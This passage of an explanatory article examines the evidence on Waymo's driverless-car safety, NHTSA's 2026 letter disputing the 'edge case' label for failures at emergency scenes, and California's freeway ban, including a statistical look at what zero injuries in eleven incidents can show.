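Shared software also has an advantage over human drivers, because one good correction can protect every car. But an update can introduce a new error just as quickly, as one did when Waymo's cars began driving past school buses. Waymo's crash figures combine all its past software versions, so they are weaker evidence about the latest one. Waymo also calculates its confidence intervals as if crashes were independent, but an error shared by its cars could cause several crashes.

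### The dispute over "edge cases"

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to developers of automated vehicles about a "clear pattern" of cars driving into emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and fire engines, and failing to respond properly to flashing lights, cones, smoke and fire. According to RTTNews' *U.S. Auto Safety Agency Orders Autonomous Vehicle Developers To Address Emergency Response* (2026), he said these were not rare "edge cases" and asked for solutions by the end of the month. The letter set no specific penalties.

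Developers often use "edge case" to mean a problem to find and fix, as Wang did when he talked about stamping them out one at a time. The label can also suggest that nobody could have prepared for the event, and Morrison objects to this second meaning. Fires and ambulances are foreseeable, so a company can test for them before it puts cars on the road, whatever its training data contains.

A fleet can regularly meet situations that a single driver rarely sees. If a car met an active emergency scene once every 100,000 miles (an invented figure), a person driving 12,000 miles a year would meet one about every eight years. Waymo's fleet, which drives about 17 million miles a month, would meet about 170 a month. Waymo defends its cars by arguing that challenging situations "happen regularly" at its scale, and that its crash rate could not be so low if the cars handled them badly. That is a fair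 argument about crashes, but a car that handles a fire scene badly may block a fire engine without hitting anything.

The pattern Morrison describes shows that the failures recur, but not what share of emergency scenes the cars handle badly. Finding that share would require companies to also report the scenes their cars passed without trouble. Streetsblog USA proposes direct testing, in which manufacturers would list foreseeable situations where the normal rules conflict with other instructions and demonstrate what the car does in each.

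### California's freeway ban

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state. The ban followed two of the freeway incidents described earlier, in the Burlingame construction zone on US Route 101 on 5 November and at the rolling roadblock on Interstate 280 the next day. The DMV called the operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working, according to Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*.

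Repeated incidents weighed heavily in the DMV's decision to impose the ban. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that Waymo had stopped its freeway rides in May after similar incidents and resumed them in July. The DMV said the November incidents happened despite the corrections Waymo had made since May. The ban will last until the company shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

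Waymo responded that the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions. It also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, while continuing tests with specialists behind the wheel. Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and that in earlier disputes it has cited its 95% reduction in serious crashes.

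The 95% figure is not an answer to the DMV because it excludes freeways. Without published freeway mileage and a count of the construction zones Waymo's cars handled correctly, we can't tell whether the error became less frequent per mile between May and November.

The lack of injuries is also weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. AutoSpies counted eleven incidents in the closed-lane recall that followed the ban, none with an injury. If each incident had a probability $q$ of causing an injury, the chance of seeing none in eleven would be $(1-q)^{11}$, which stays above 5% until $q$ reaches about 24%. Eleven incidents without an injury therefore don't rule out an injury rate of nearly one in four. The true rate may be far lower, but measuring it on the road would require letting the cars keep driving into zones where people are working.
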